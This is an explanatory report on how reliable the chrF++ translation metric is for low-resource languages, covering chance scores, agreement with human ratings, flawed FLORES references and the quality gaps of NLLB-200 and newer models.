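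A translation that shares no words with the reference rarely scores zero. For example, the output "several farmers lost their animals to disease last winter" has a chrF++ of 14.6 against the reference "the museum opens at nine and closes late in the evening". About two-thirds of the output's single letters match, because English sentences all use the same common letters. The output also matches on 35% of letter pairs and 9% of three-letter runs, but on nothing longer. Averaging over eight lengths gives nearly 15%. Common words can raise the score further: "several farmers in the region lost their animals to disease" scores 20.4, mostly because it shares "in the" with the reference.

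Results for very weak systems fall in the same range. On BOUQuET, the 16 systems that Alastruey and colleagues compared averaged between 8.2 and 14.3 into languages with practically no parallel text. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came first, ahead of the team's own specialised models, but this ranking is probably little evidence of how well it writes these languages. In their Bible test, which covers 1,560 target languages, the team describes the older systems' output as near random level for all but the best 300 to 400 languages. Mirzakhalov and colleagues trained four small models on 6,400 to 8,000 sentence pairs each and tested them on news. The models' BLEU scores were practically zero, between 0.08 and 0.31, but their chrF scores, converted to a 100-point scale, ranged from 9 to 20. This roughly matches the Google conversion, in which a BLEU of zero corresponds to a chrF of 20.

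The chrF++ score that unrelated sentences get by chance depends on the script. Two unrelated Chinese sentences share few characters, and the Ethiopic script, used for Amharic, has a few hundred characters where English has 26 letters. The base version of Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral, averages only 4.6 when translating into Amharic. A score of 15 may therefore mean a worthless translation in a Latin-script language but a respectable one for a short Chinese sentence. Fon's 20.6 in the test by Choenni and colleagues is close to what unrelated English sentences can get, although nobody in these studies measured the chance score for Fon itself.

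### Which comparisons hold

chrF++ works best when the target language, the test set and the references stay the same. If two systems translate the same sentences into Wolof, the spelling and word length of Wolof affect both scores in much the same way. Small differences still need care. Bapna and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate a large one, and out of English the imitators beat their teacher by 1.1 points on average. The team thinks this is mostly an artefact: people had translated the references from English, and imitators tend to write in the stiff style of translated text.

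Tracking one language over time works for the same reason, as long as the test set and the program's settings don't change.

Scores for translation into English from many source languages are also comparable, but they don't necessarily match human ratings. In the Google test, translation into English from Meiteilon, a language of north-eastern India, had a chrF of 62.9 and an average rating of 3.5, while translation from Lingala had a chrF of 32.3 and an average rating of 4.8. Each language had its own raters, and the team warns that such ratings are hard to compare across languages, so it is unclear whether the chrF scores or the ratings are misleading.

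Ranking target languages by raw score doesn't work. *LingBench++* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about languages, reports fairly high chrF scores for Latin and Cyrillic scripts and lower medians for Ethiopic and Tifinagh, the script of the Berber languages. Some of the Ethiopic shortfall must come from the metric, because most Ethiopic characters represent a consonant and vowel together. Modern Tifinagh is an alphabet, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and raw scores don't distinguish the two cases.

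Alastruey and colleagues found that some of their translations, such as those from Amis (a language of Taiwan) into Chinese and from Aguaruna (a language of Peru) into Spanish, seemed better than translations from the same languages into English. They suggest that these pairs may have more training data, or that the result comes from the metrics, which are "generally not intended for comparisons between different target languages". That experiment used xCOMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings, so replacing chrF++ with a learned metric doesn't remove the problem.

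### Whether the large patterns survive

A defender of these comparisons could accept all of this and still argue that it hardly affects the main finding, because low-resource languages score badly in both translation directions and on other metrics.

Scores into English also fall steeply as parallel text gets scarcer. The other language's script can't cause that drop through the metric, which compares only English text in this direction. Comparing the two directions also separates some cases correctly. Japanese scores badly only as a target, which is what one would expect if the metric is to blame. But scores into English can't show how badly a model writes the other language, and in the other direction, both weak writing and a metric that penalizes the language lower the score.

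In the comparison by Alastruey and colleagues, chrF++ and BLASER 3, a learned metric that needs no reference, mostly rank the systems in the same order. This is only limited evidence that chrF++ is fair across languages, because the two metrics could rank the systems identically even if both were unfair to Amharic.

Human ratings suggest that translation direction affects quality less than the differences in automatic scores would indicate. Mirzakhalov and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to rate 14 of their systems, with the same person judging both directions of a language pair where possible. For pairs with a moderate amount of data, the ratings for the two directions were much closer together than the BLEU and chrF scores, and the team called the BLEU differences exaggerated and even misleading.

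A large gap is therefore usually better evidence that quality differs than of how much it differs. When two languages share an alphabet and put spaces between words, the distortions above are all much smaller than the 47 points between French and Fon, except in very short examples. We can learn almost nothing about quality from a 28-point gap between Italian and Chinese. Averages by resource level mix both kinds of gap, and they probably understate the inequality because the best-resourced group almost certainly includes Chinese and Japanese, whose low scores pull its average down.

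## How well chrF++ agrees with human judges in low-resource languages

Within one language, every system's output uses the same script and spelling, so chrF++ should at least rank good translations above bad ones. Researchers check this by asking bilingual people to rate translations and measuring how well chrF++ scores agree with those ratings. For low-resource languages, the agreement is moderate. Learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, agree with people much better than chrF++ does in languages with plenty of data, but most lose that advantage where their training data is scarce.

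### Human ratings with XSTS

Meta's researchers use XSTS, a scale from 1 to 5 on which bilingual people rate how well a translation keeps the meaning of its source sentence. A 5 means the two sentences have the same meaning, a 3 means they differ only in minor details, and a 1 means they have little in common. Raters ignore style, so a clumsy translation can get a 5. They compare the translation with the source rather than a reference translation, so unusual word choices don't lower the score.

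Raters for one language may be stricter than raters for another. Costa-jussà and colleagues therefore had the groups rate a common set of sentences and used those ratings to adjust each group's scores, a step they call calibration.

The newer version, XSTS+R+P, also lowers the rating if the translation has the wrong register (too casual for a boss, for example) or would confuse someone reading the whole paragraph. Three people rate each sentence, and the median is its score. Alastruey and colleagues compared the two versions on 14 translation directions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.80 for XSTS+R+P and 0.57 for the original. Some of that agreement may come from quality control, because Meta sent back batches in which raters too often differed by two points or more. Agreement between raters matters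 because no metric can be expected to match human ratings much better than the raters match each other.

### Two tests with different designs

Both of Meta's studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues gave each translation direction one chrF++ score and one average human rating, then compared how the two ranked the directions. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.687 for corpus-level chrF++ and 0.710 for spBLEU.

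The 2026 study by Alastruey and colleagues uses Met-BOUQuET, a collection of human XSTS+R+P ratings for translations of BOUQuET sentences. It covers 119 language varieties and 161 translation directions, 73% of which don't involve English. For the 144 directions with reference translations, the study calculated the rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings of individual sentences within each direction, then averaged over directions. chrF++ reached 0.414 and BLEU 0.318. The best learned metrics reached 0.47 to 0.49, depending on whether they used the source, the reference or both, and up to 0.52 after a correction for output in the wrong language.

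The 2022 test used scores for whole test sets, in which differences in wording partly even out, while the 2026 test used scores for single sentences, so the drop from 0.687 to 0.414 doesn't mean that chrF++ got worse. Translation quality also usually varies more between directions than between sentences within one direction, and big differences are easier to rank. French to Zarma and English to Plains Cree were among the directions with the lowest correlations in 2026 because they contain very few good translations.

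The 2022 design tests whether chrF++ scores are higher for the translation directions a system handles well, so its result includes all the distortions between languages and scripts described in the previous section. The 2026 design removes most of these distortions by comparing only sentences in the same target language, and it tests whether better-translated sentences get higher scores. Neither study quite tests what most researchers use chrF++ for, which is deciding which of two systems translates better into a language such as Wolof.

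### Comparing systems at WMT25

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 automatic scorers on the output of around 20 translation systems per language pair. To compare whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which is high when a metric's scores lead to the same conclusions as human ratings about which system is better and how certain the difference is. Averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, plain chrF scored 0.789, the learned metric COMET-22 scored 0.709, and GPT-4.1, which the organisers simply asked to grade the translations, scored 0.849.

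chrF did surprisingly well on individual texts. The measure is roughly the share of pairs of translations of the same text that a metric ranks in the same order as the human rater.

| Metric | Whole systems | Individual texts |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (compares word meanings with the reference) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
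| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |

Only YiSi-1 beat chrF on individual texts, but the margins were tiny and none of the metrics scored well. A control metric that used only the translation, without the source or the reference, still scored 0.494.

The organisers could not fully explain why chrF outranked trained metrics. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, many as long as a paragraph, and a wider range of languages than in earlier years. People rated only the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF, and this may have helped chrF. A clearer cause is that some translation systems are optimised to score well on trained metrics. Leaving those systems out raised COMET-22's score for whole systems from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786.

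This is only weak evidence about low-resource languages, because most of the 14 language pairs involve languages such as Czech, Russian and Japanese. Maasai was in the competition, but its reference translations weren't ready in time.

### Where learned metrics lose their lead

Alastruey and colleagues group translation directions by the resource level of the source and target languages. Here "low" covers every language below the team's "high" level, which starts at 50 million sentence pairs. The table gives the average sentence-level correlation with human ratings.

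| Metric | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.418 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.389 |
| BLEU | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.346 | 0.262 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| MetricX | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.470 | 0.489 |

chrF++ stays within a narrow range, from 0.389 to 0.430. xCOMET is far ahead between well-resourced languages but falls from 0.601 to 0.385 between low-resource ones, slightly below chrF++. MetricX keeps a small lead, and BLASER 3 a lead of 0.10. The table flatters the learned metrics a little, because it shows the best-performing version of each metric in each group.

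The collapse follows from how learned metrics work. Most start with an encoder, a network trained on large amounts of text to turn sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Developers then train it further on human ratings to predict a score from the numbers for the source, the translation and usually the reference. Both stages can lack data for a language. If the encoder's training text includes little Wolof, it represents Wolof sentences poorly, and if the ratings include no Wolof, the metric has not been trained to recognize a bad Wolof translation. chrF++ avoids this problem because it needs no training data.

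BLASER 3 is Meta's attempt to fix this. It uses an encoder that covers more than 1,600 languages, which Meta kept fixed so that further training couldn't make it worse at rare ones. Meta trained a small network on top of the encoder with 1.6 million human ratings in 204 translation directions. It also added 10 million synthetic examples, in which MetricX had rated translations using a reference, and trained BLASER 3 to predict those ratings without the reference.

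In a test on 77 directions, BLASER 3 reached a correlation of 0.55, against 0.47 for MetricX and 0.43 for xCOMET. All three scored the translation from the source alone. BLASER 3's advantage over MetricX was large for translation into English (0.65 against 0.52) but absent for translation out of English (0.46 against 0.47). The team attributes this to errors in the translations, which the encoder handles less well than well-formed source sentences. This is a serious limitation because translation systems are weakest when writing in the low-resource language.

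BLASER 3 also had an advantage in these tests because its training data included other Met-BOUQuET ratings from the same 77 translation directions, and Meta chose the machine-made examples to match the benchmark's directions. Its lead over chrF++ could be smaller in languages for which nobody has collected ratings.

### Metrics built for African languages

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by collecting ratings in low-resource languages. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) combined ratings from well-resourced languages with an encoder trained on African ones, and reached an average rank correlation of 0.441 with human judges. In *SSA-COMET* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues collected more than 63,000 ratings of news translations into 13 African languages and trained a new metric on them.

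They tested it on ten of the languages. The last column below shows how well the two raters for each language agreed on 300 shared translations. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) recommend this comparison for subject areas that a metric hasn't seen before, and it is just as useful for languages.

| Target language | chrF++ | COMET-22 | SSA-COMET | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
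| Amharic | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Hausa | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.502 | 0.476 |
| Kikuyu | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Twi | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Wolof | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.732 | 0.648 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.327 | 0.580 |
| Average of all ten | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.626 | 0.627 |

COMET-22, which was trained mostly on European languages, agrees with human judges less than chrF++ does in eight of the ten languages. It does better in Amharic and barely better in Hausa, the only two of the ten in the training data of its encoder, XLM-RoBERTa. SSA-COMET beats chrF++ in every language except Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique. Emakhuwa is missing from SSA-COMET's encoder and from its ratings, and chrF++ beats every learned metric in the test on that language.

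On average, SSA-COMET agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other. The low numbers for Hausa therefore reflect disagreement between raters as much as weaknesses in the metrics. In Zulu, the two raters' rankings correlated at only 0.107, and Li and colleagues left Zulu out of the test.

The values in the chrF++ column are probably too high. Before the test, the team removed translations whose human rating was in the top fifth and whose chrF score was in the bottom fifth, or the reverse. They did this to remove careless ratings, but it would also remove chrF's worst errors.

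Large language models can also score translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five rated examples, reached 0.625 on average and 0.487 for Emakhuwa, the best result for that language. Newer models may do better, but using a large model costs far more than running a small metric, and companies change or withdraw models, which makes old scores hard to reproduce.

Most of the world's languages have no human ratings for training a learned metric, and often no encoder covers them. chrF++ needs only a reference translation, takes very little compute, and gives the same score for the same text no matter who runs it. It is also a useful check on learned metrics. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which evaluates translations of scientific text, uses SSA-COMET as its main metric and also reports chrF. A large gap between the two can reveal fluent text that doesn't match the source, which COMET metrics tend to penalize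 too little.

### What chrF++ misses

Even in a language with good references, chrF++ treats all words as equally important, apart from their length. In one case that Alastruey and colleagues describe, a system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger." Under the XSTS+R+P guidelines this deserves a 2, because the crucial information is wrong. Here is how two translations score against the reference "one of the cucumbers grew bigger":

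| Output | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| one of the cucumbers became larger | 63.5 |
| one of the tomatoes grew bigger | 61.5 |

The correct translation scores only two points higher. Learned metrics also scored the tomato sentence too high, so the problem isn't limited to metrics that match letters.

Marking individual errors would expose this mistake. For its October competition, WMT (2026) asked participants to mark each translation error as minor or major, in 21 language pairs. It takes 10 points off 100 for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so a translation whose only major error was one wrong vegetable, with no minor errors, would still score 90.

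Errors in register are harder to catch. A Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi with my family" left out only the word "man". Human raters scored it very low because it lost the informal tone, but automatic metrics rated it much higher. Leaving out a three-letter word also hardly affects chrF++. These examples come from a small manual comparison of translations in both directions between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. Register mistakes may be more common and more serious in languages that mark respect in verbs and pronouns.

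chrF++ also can't detect a translation that is wrong only in context, because it compares sentences one at a time. In a dialogue about a forgotten purse, a Swedish speaker asks the other person to bring it along, and the system translated the request as "take it kindly". A reader who sees only that sentence might accept it.

Translation into Egyptian Arabic also had one of the lowest correlations. Many of the translations kept the meaning but were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic, so human raters marked them down. They probably still get fairly high chrF++ scores, as Spanish output does when the task asks for Portuguese.

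### Correcting for the wrong language

Learned metrics can do even worse when the output is in the wrong language, because they compare meanings. A perfect French translation may score well when the user asked for Wolof.

Alastruey and colleagues corrected for this with GlotLID, a program that identifies languages and reports its confidence from 0 to 1. They multiplied each metric's score by GlotLID's confidence that the text was in the requested language. If a metric gives a translation 0.80 but GlotLID is only 5% confident that it is Wolof, the corrected score is 0.04. They had to rescale MetricX first because its scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst.

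| Metric and what it compares with the translation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3, source | 0.474 | 0.523 |
| MetricX, source and reference | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| xCOMET, source | 0.316 | 0.391 |
| chrF++, reference | 0.414 | 0.404 |

The correction helps metrics that use only the source most, since they have no other information about which language the translation should be in, but it makes chrF++ slightly worse. Text in the wrong language usually shares few long runs of letters with the reference, so the correction probably adds little to chrF++ except GlotLID's mistakes, which are likely to be more frequent for small languages. The team recommends building language identification into future metrics.

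### Errors in the references

The correlations above treat the reference as a correct translation. For some languages it isn't.

For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had volunteers review the public FLORES sentences in their native languages and correct errors. FLORES has a development set for tuning systems and a test set, which most published scores come from.

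| Language | Development sentences corrected | Test sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not reviewed | 8.2% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |

The ninefold difference between the two Hausa sets suggests that either the original translators or the reviewers worked differently on them. Many of the Hausa errors looked like machine translation, and some of the same wrong words appeared in Google Translate's output. For example, the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood had become a phrase meaning roughly "planned parents". If the references did come partly from a machine, systems that make the same mistakes would score higher, so bad references don't always lower scores.

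The team didn't rescore any translation systems, so nobody knows how much the corrections change chrF++ scores. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest for most of these languages. If each corrected sentence's score changed by ten points, the average would move by 0.7 points on the Hausa test set and 2.2 on the Zulu set. Shifts of that size could still reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

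*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a native speaker who checked FLORES-101 in Yorùbá found misspellings, inconsistent spellings of the same word and wrong tone marks. Correctly spelled translations get lower chrF++ scores when the references contain these errors.

The most worrying results come from *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025), in which one native speaker per language checked the first 50 development sentences of FLORES+.

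| Language | Correct, out of 50 | With critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

The quality score gives full marks for a correct sentence and less for one with minor, major or critical errors. Meta required a score of 90 but never published its exact formula, so Taguchi and colleagues devised their own. With an alternative formula that counts errors per word, Twi passes at 94 and the other three languages still fail.

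In Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in northern Myanmar, the errors changed what sentences mean. In one English sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because of the traffic. In the Jinghpaw version, someone told people to move sideways and organise the houses that were blocking the way. Many of the South Azerbaijani errors were much smaller, such as a missing invisible character that separates letters within a word.

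Percentages based on one rater and 50 sentences per language are not reliable, and another speaker might have been more lenient. But a second rater is unlikely to find most of the Jinghpaw sentences acceptable, and a system that translated the English correctly into Jinghpaw would lose points for doing so.

Taguchi and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model on Jinghpaw stories and example sentences from a dictionary, and tested it on translation from English:

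| Test set | Original NLLB | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| Unseen text from the story collection | 25.9 | 35.8 |
| Textbook dialogues | 43.0 | 48.0 |

The model's FLORES+ score fell after the training, but its scores on the other two tests rose. The gain on stories is unsurprising, because the model had trained on text from the same collection. The gain on dialogues is better evidence, although there are only 222 of them. The FLORES+ score may have fallen because the reference translations are bad or because folk tales are poor preparation for translating news and travel guides, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, anyone choosing between the two models on FLORES+ alone would probably pick the one that is worse at everyday Jinghpaw.

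Metrics that compare the translation directly with the source avoid bad references. In the African test, SSA-COMET's average correlation fell only from 0.626 to 0.579 without a reference, and Gemini's from 0.625 to 0.603. For Emakhuwa, however, SSA-COMET's correlation fell from 0.327 to 0.237, far below the 0.414 for chrF++ with a reference.

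## How large the gaps are in NLLB-200 and newer systems

In 2026, Alastruey and colleagues measured NLLB-200's gaps by averaging its chrF++ scores over the languages at each resource level. They tested the 3.3-billion-parameter version on FLORES+ and BOUQuET, translating into and out of English.

| Resource level of the other language | FLORES+ into English | FLORES+ out of English | BOUQuET into English | BOUQuET out of English |
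|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63.5 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Mid | 55.3 | 44.3 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| Very low | 49.3 | 32.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| All languages in the set | 54.2 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 31.3 |

At the low level, between mid and very low, the model scored 50.9 into English on FLORES+. On BOUQuET, it scored 32.1 into English and 24.6 out of it. For the 53 BOUQuET varieties at the zero level, the averages were 22.7 into English and 13.2 out of it.

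On FLORES+, the gap between the high and very low levels is 14 points when translating into English and 25 points when translating out of it. The 14-point gap is more reliable because the target language is always English, while the 25-point gap also reflects differences in script and spelling between target languages.

On BOUQuET the same gaps are 36 and 45 points. The choice of languages can explain the difference from FLORES+, but harder sentences can't, since well-resourced languages score about as well on both test sets. FLORES+ grew out of the test set that Meta built for NLLB-200, so Meta trained the model on nearly all of its languages, while BOUQuET includes many that NLLB-200 never covered. NLLB-200 needs a label for each language it reads or writes. For an unsupported language, the team used the label of a related supported language or, if there was none, of a supported language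 from the same region. When translating into an unsupported language, the model therefore writes a different one, and its chrF++ score reflects only what the two languages have in common.

Unrelated sentences in a Latin-script language can score about 15 by chance, so averages of 17.5 and 13.2 suggest that much of the output is worthless. With averages this low, a gap of 45 to 50 points is close to the largest this test could show.

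### Scores for single languages

Languages at the same level can have very different scores. Choenni and colleagues published a score for translation from English into each of nearly 200 varieties. The translations are by the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. All the languages in this selection use the Latin alphabet.

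| Target language | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 67.5 |
| French | 67.2 |
| Welsh | 65.6 |
| Maltese | 63.7 |
| Swahili | 62.3 |
| Spanish | 54.7 |
| Hausa | 53.8 |
| Icelandic | 48.0 |
| Twi | 40.7 |
| Guarani | 34.0 |
| Wolof | 30.8 |
| Yoruba | 29.3 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 28.6 |
| Fon | 20.6 |
| Dyula | 17.9 |

Spanish scores 11 points below Welsh, although Spanish has far more parallel text. NLLB-200 probably doesn't translate into Welsh better than into Spanish, so a gap of about ten points between two languages is weak evidence of a difference in quality, even when they share an alphabet. The gaps at the bottom of the table are several times larger.

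Their sample of 100 development sentences per language is small, but we can check the scores against a larger test. *ChatGPT MT* (2023), a comparison of OpenAI's chatbot with dedicated translation systems, lists scores for the largest NLLB-200 on all 1,012 FLORES-200 test sentences. In 14 of the 20 languages in its main comparison, the two scores differ by about three points or less. Hausa has 53.5 in one and 53.8 in the other. In the remaining six they differ by four to eight points, most of all for Latvian (54.8 and 47.0). Because the two sets of scores come from different models and different sentences, the per-language scores are good enough to show a quality gap between Hausa and Wolof, but not to rank Wolof against Yoruba.

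Of the varieties that Choenni and colleagues scored, 25 fall below 30. Four of these are Japanese, Cantonese and Chinese in its two scripts, whose low scores are largely due to the metric. Fifteen are African, counting Kanuri twice because it appears in two scripts. This concentration of low scores among African languages is a much clearer pattern than the averages show. Languages with the most text in the training data of XLM-R, a widely used multilingual model, averaged 52.5, and languages absent from that data averaged 40.3. But scores for the 106 languages in that last group range from 11.4 (Kanuri in Arabic script) to 63.7 (Maltese).

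The same model can also score very differently on one language depending on the script. Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, scores 42.4 in Latin script and 18.4 in Arabic script. Banjar, also from Indonesia, scores 46.0 in Latin script and 21.1 in Arabic script, and Kashmiri scores 32.7 in Arabic script and 20.7 in Devanagari. The Acehnese and Banjar reference translations use the same words in both scripts. A single average for Acehnese would hide the much lower score for people who read it in Arabic script.

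### Languages that models can read but not write

Someone who knows Spanish can follow a Portuguese newspaper but would make constant mistakes writing Portuguese. Translation models have the same problem on a larger scale. To translate into English, which it already writes fluently, a model needs to recognise enough words, names and sentence patterns to work out the meaning. Translating out of English requires it to produce the right word, ending and spelling every time.

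Low scores for translation out of English seem to come mostly from the difficulty of writing the target language, rather than from English being a poor source. Alastruey and colleagues tested the effect of the source language by pairing each BOUQuET language with a better-resourced language from the same region, such as Spanish for Basque and for many Indigenous languages of Latin America. Changing the source from English to this neighbour lowered OMT-LLaMA's average chrF++ slightly, from 32.8 to 30.0. The comparison is fair because the target languages and references stay the same. By contrast, translation into the neighbour was often worse than translation into English, according to the learned metric xCOMET.

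NLLB-200 is relatively good at writing languages other than English, ranking higher among the tested systems when translating out of English than into it. Alastruey and colleagues think this shows that developers of newer systems, themselves included, still invest too little in writing diverse languages.

The team also estimated how many languages the models can translate from. They translated from 1,560 languages into English using the Bible test and set a threshold of 2.5 on the XSTS+R+P scale. An average above 2.5 means roughly that the system conveys a sentence's core meaning in most cases. A threshold of 3.5 marks good quality.

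| System | Languages above 2.5 | Languages above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 221 | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB | 416 | about 130 |
| OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion parameters | 440 | about 130 |

Meta's newer models can more or less understand 440 languages, 28% of those tested and twice as many as earlier models could. They translate only 130 (8%) well, which is no increase.

The team calculated MetricX scores for these translations, which no person had rated, and converted the scores to the human rating scale using a curve fitted to ratings of BOUQuET translations into English. The counts are rough because the curve may not fit biblical language, but the team used the same conversion for all three systems.

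NLLB-200 passed the bar on 221 languages in the Bible test, but the test includes only about 150 of the languages the model officially supports. It must therefore have passed on at least 70 languages that it doesn't officially support. This is strong evidence that models can learn the basics of a language from its relatives.

When translating out of English, the OMT models stayed above near-random level for about 1,200 languages, compared with 300 to 400 for the older systems. This doesn't mean that their translations into all 1,200 are useful, and the team says that none of its metrics can judge whether text in such rare languages is grammatical or natural.

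### General-purpose language models against NLLB-200

When chatbots became popular, they translated most languages poorly. *ChatGPT MT* tested the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 on translation from English into 203 varieties. It did not test translation into English because the models had probably seen the English sentences in training. The largest NLLB-200 model scored higher than ChatGPT in 169 of 201 languages (84.1%), and its average over all 201 was about 12 chrF++ points higher. ChatGPT scored higher in 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones, by the one-million-pair definition. Google Translate beat both, but it covered only 115 of the languages.

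Part of the problem was that ChatGPT wrote in the requested language only 72% of the time, or 83% when the prompt included five example translations. Without examples, it couldn't produce the script of Santali, a language of India with its own writing system. With five examples, it imitated the characters, and its chrF++ score rose from 0.3 to 13.8 even though the text made no sense.

GPT-4 narrowed the gap. In a sample of 20 languages, it scored 6.5 points higher than ChatGPT on average, and most of the improvement was in low-resource languages. For Swati, a language of southern Africa, the score rose from 6.7 to 24.1, still far below NLLB-200's 43.3.

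By 2026, open-weight general-purpose models had almost caught up on some measures. The table shows average chrF++ scores for translation out of English on BOUQuET, from the comparison by Alastruey and colleagues. GPT-OSS comes from OpenAI and Gemma 3 from Google. Tower+ is a large language model specialised for translation.

| System (billions of parameters) | High | Mid | Low | Very low | Zero |
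|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3.3) | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA (8) | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Tower+ (72) | 58.9 | 26.9 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 match NLLB-200 on the best-resourced languages but fall behind it on mid-resource ones. Tower+ has the best score for translation from high-resource languages into English, 66.5, but its scores drop sharply when it translates into other languages. For low-resource languages, the ranking depends on which languages the test includes. On BOUQuET, GPT-OSS is slightly ahead of NLLB-200 out of English, and Gemma 3 is ahead of it into English (34.8 against 32.1). On FLORES+, NLLB-200 leads into English with 50.9, against 42.9 for GPT-OSS and 43.1 for Tower+. The rankings probably differ because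 NLLB-200's advantage is mostly limited to the languages Meta built it for.

When translating out of English, OMT-LLaMA improves most on NLLB-200 for languages at the low resource level, where it scores six points more. It gains little at the very low and zero levels, and it is slightly worse than NLLB-200 for high-resource languages. The smallest OMT-LLaMA, with 1 billion parameters, averages 33.5 over both directions, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averages 32.9, so specialising a model for translation can make up for a large difference in size.

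Small general-purpose models have the widest gaps. *Are Small Language Models the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-4o-mini, on the 200 languages of FLORES-200, mostly translating into English. A larger model, Gemma 3, scored the translations from 0 to 1 for meaning and naturalness. The small models did much worse than GPT-4o-mini on languages such as Sinhala, Luxembourgish and Silesian, but the difference was far smaller for major languages. Many Niger-Congo and Austronesian languages and the smaller Afro-Asiatic ones had the lowest scores. These gaps affect people who need a model that runs on a phone or offline, since they are limited to small models.

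### Human ratings of OMT and its strongest rivals

Human ratings are better evidence than any of these scores. Alastruey and colleagues collected XSTS+R+P ratings for 57 translation directions covering 80 language varieties. In each direction, they compared an OMT-LLaMA model with the competing system that scored best on automatic metrics. In this table, "high" combines the high and mid levels (at least one million sentence pairs), and "low" combines the low and very low levels.

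| Source to target | Directions | OMT-LLaMA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to high | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| High to low | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low to high | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Low to low | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

OMT-LLaMA had the higher average in 44 of the 57 directions and never trailed by more than 0.3. The rivals scored 1.61 when translating from high-resource into low-resource languages, near the bottom of a scale that starts at 1, and 2.69 in the opposite direction. These ratings don't depend on chrF++, and they support the view that writing a low-resource language is harder for models than reading one, although the two groups contain different languages.

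Human ratings also show a gap that barely appears in chrF++ scores. On BOUQuET, when translating out of English, OMT-LLaMA scores about five chrF++ points higher than GPT-OSS at the low level and three points higher at the very low level. Human ratings rise from 1.61 for GPT-OSS to 2.99 for OMT-LLaMA, roughly the difference between unusable text and text that usually gets the main point across.

Even so, OMT-LLaMA scores 4.03 on a five-point scale between high-resource languages and 2.99 into low-resource ones, a gap of about one point. In three directions, most translations by both systems got the lowest possible score: Hausa to Kanuri in Arabic script, Spanish to Tzotzil, and Purepecha to Spanish. Tzotzil and Purepecha are Indigenous languages of Mexico. The largest gains included Indonesian to Batak Angkola (a language of Sumatra) and French to and from Wolof. The team says the overall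 improvement from 2.67 to 3.38 took many directions from useless to useful, but only halfway to really good.

Meta was testing its own models, and it relied on automatic metrics to choose the competing systems. These metrics can rank the wrong system first for a rare language. The larger limitation is that Meta compared its models only with open-weight models, which left out the strongest commercial ones.

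### Frontier models in 2026

Commercial models have overtaken NLLB-200 for many languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with NLLB-200 in up to 40 languages to choose a translator for a study of how models forget facts. GPT-5.4 judged pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced each one. On average, it preferred GPT-5.2 to NLLB-200 in 94.8% of cases, and it preferred the weakest of the nine models to NLLB-200 in 82.4%.

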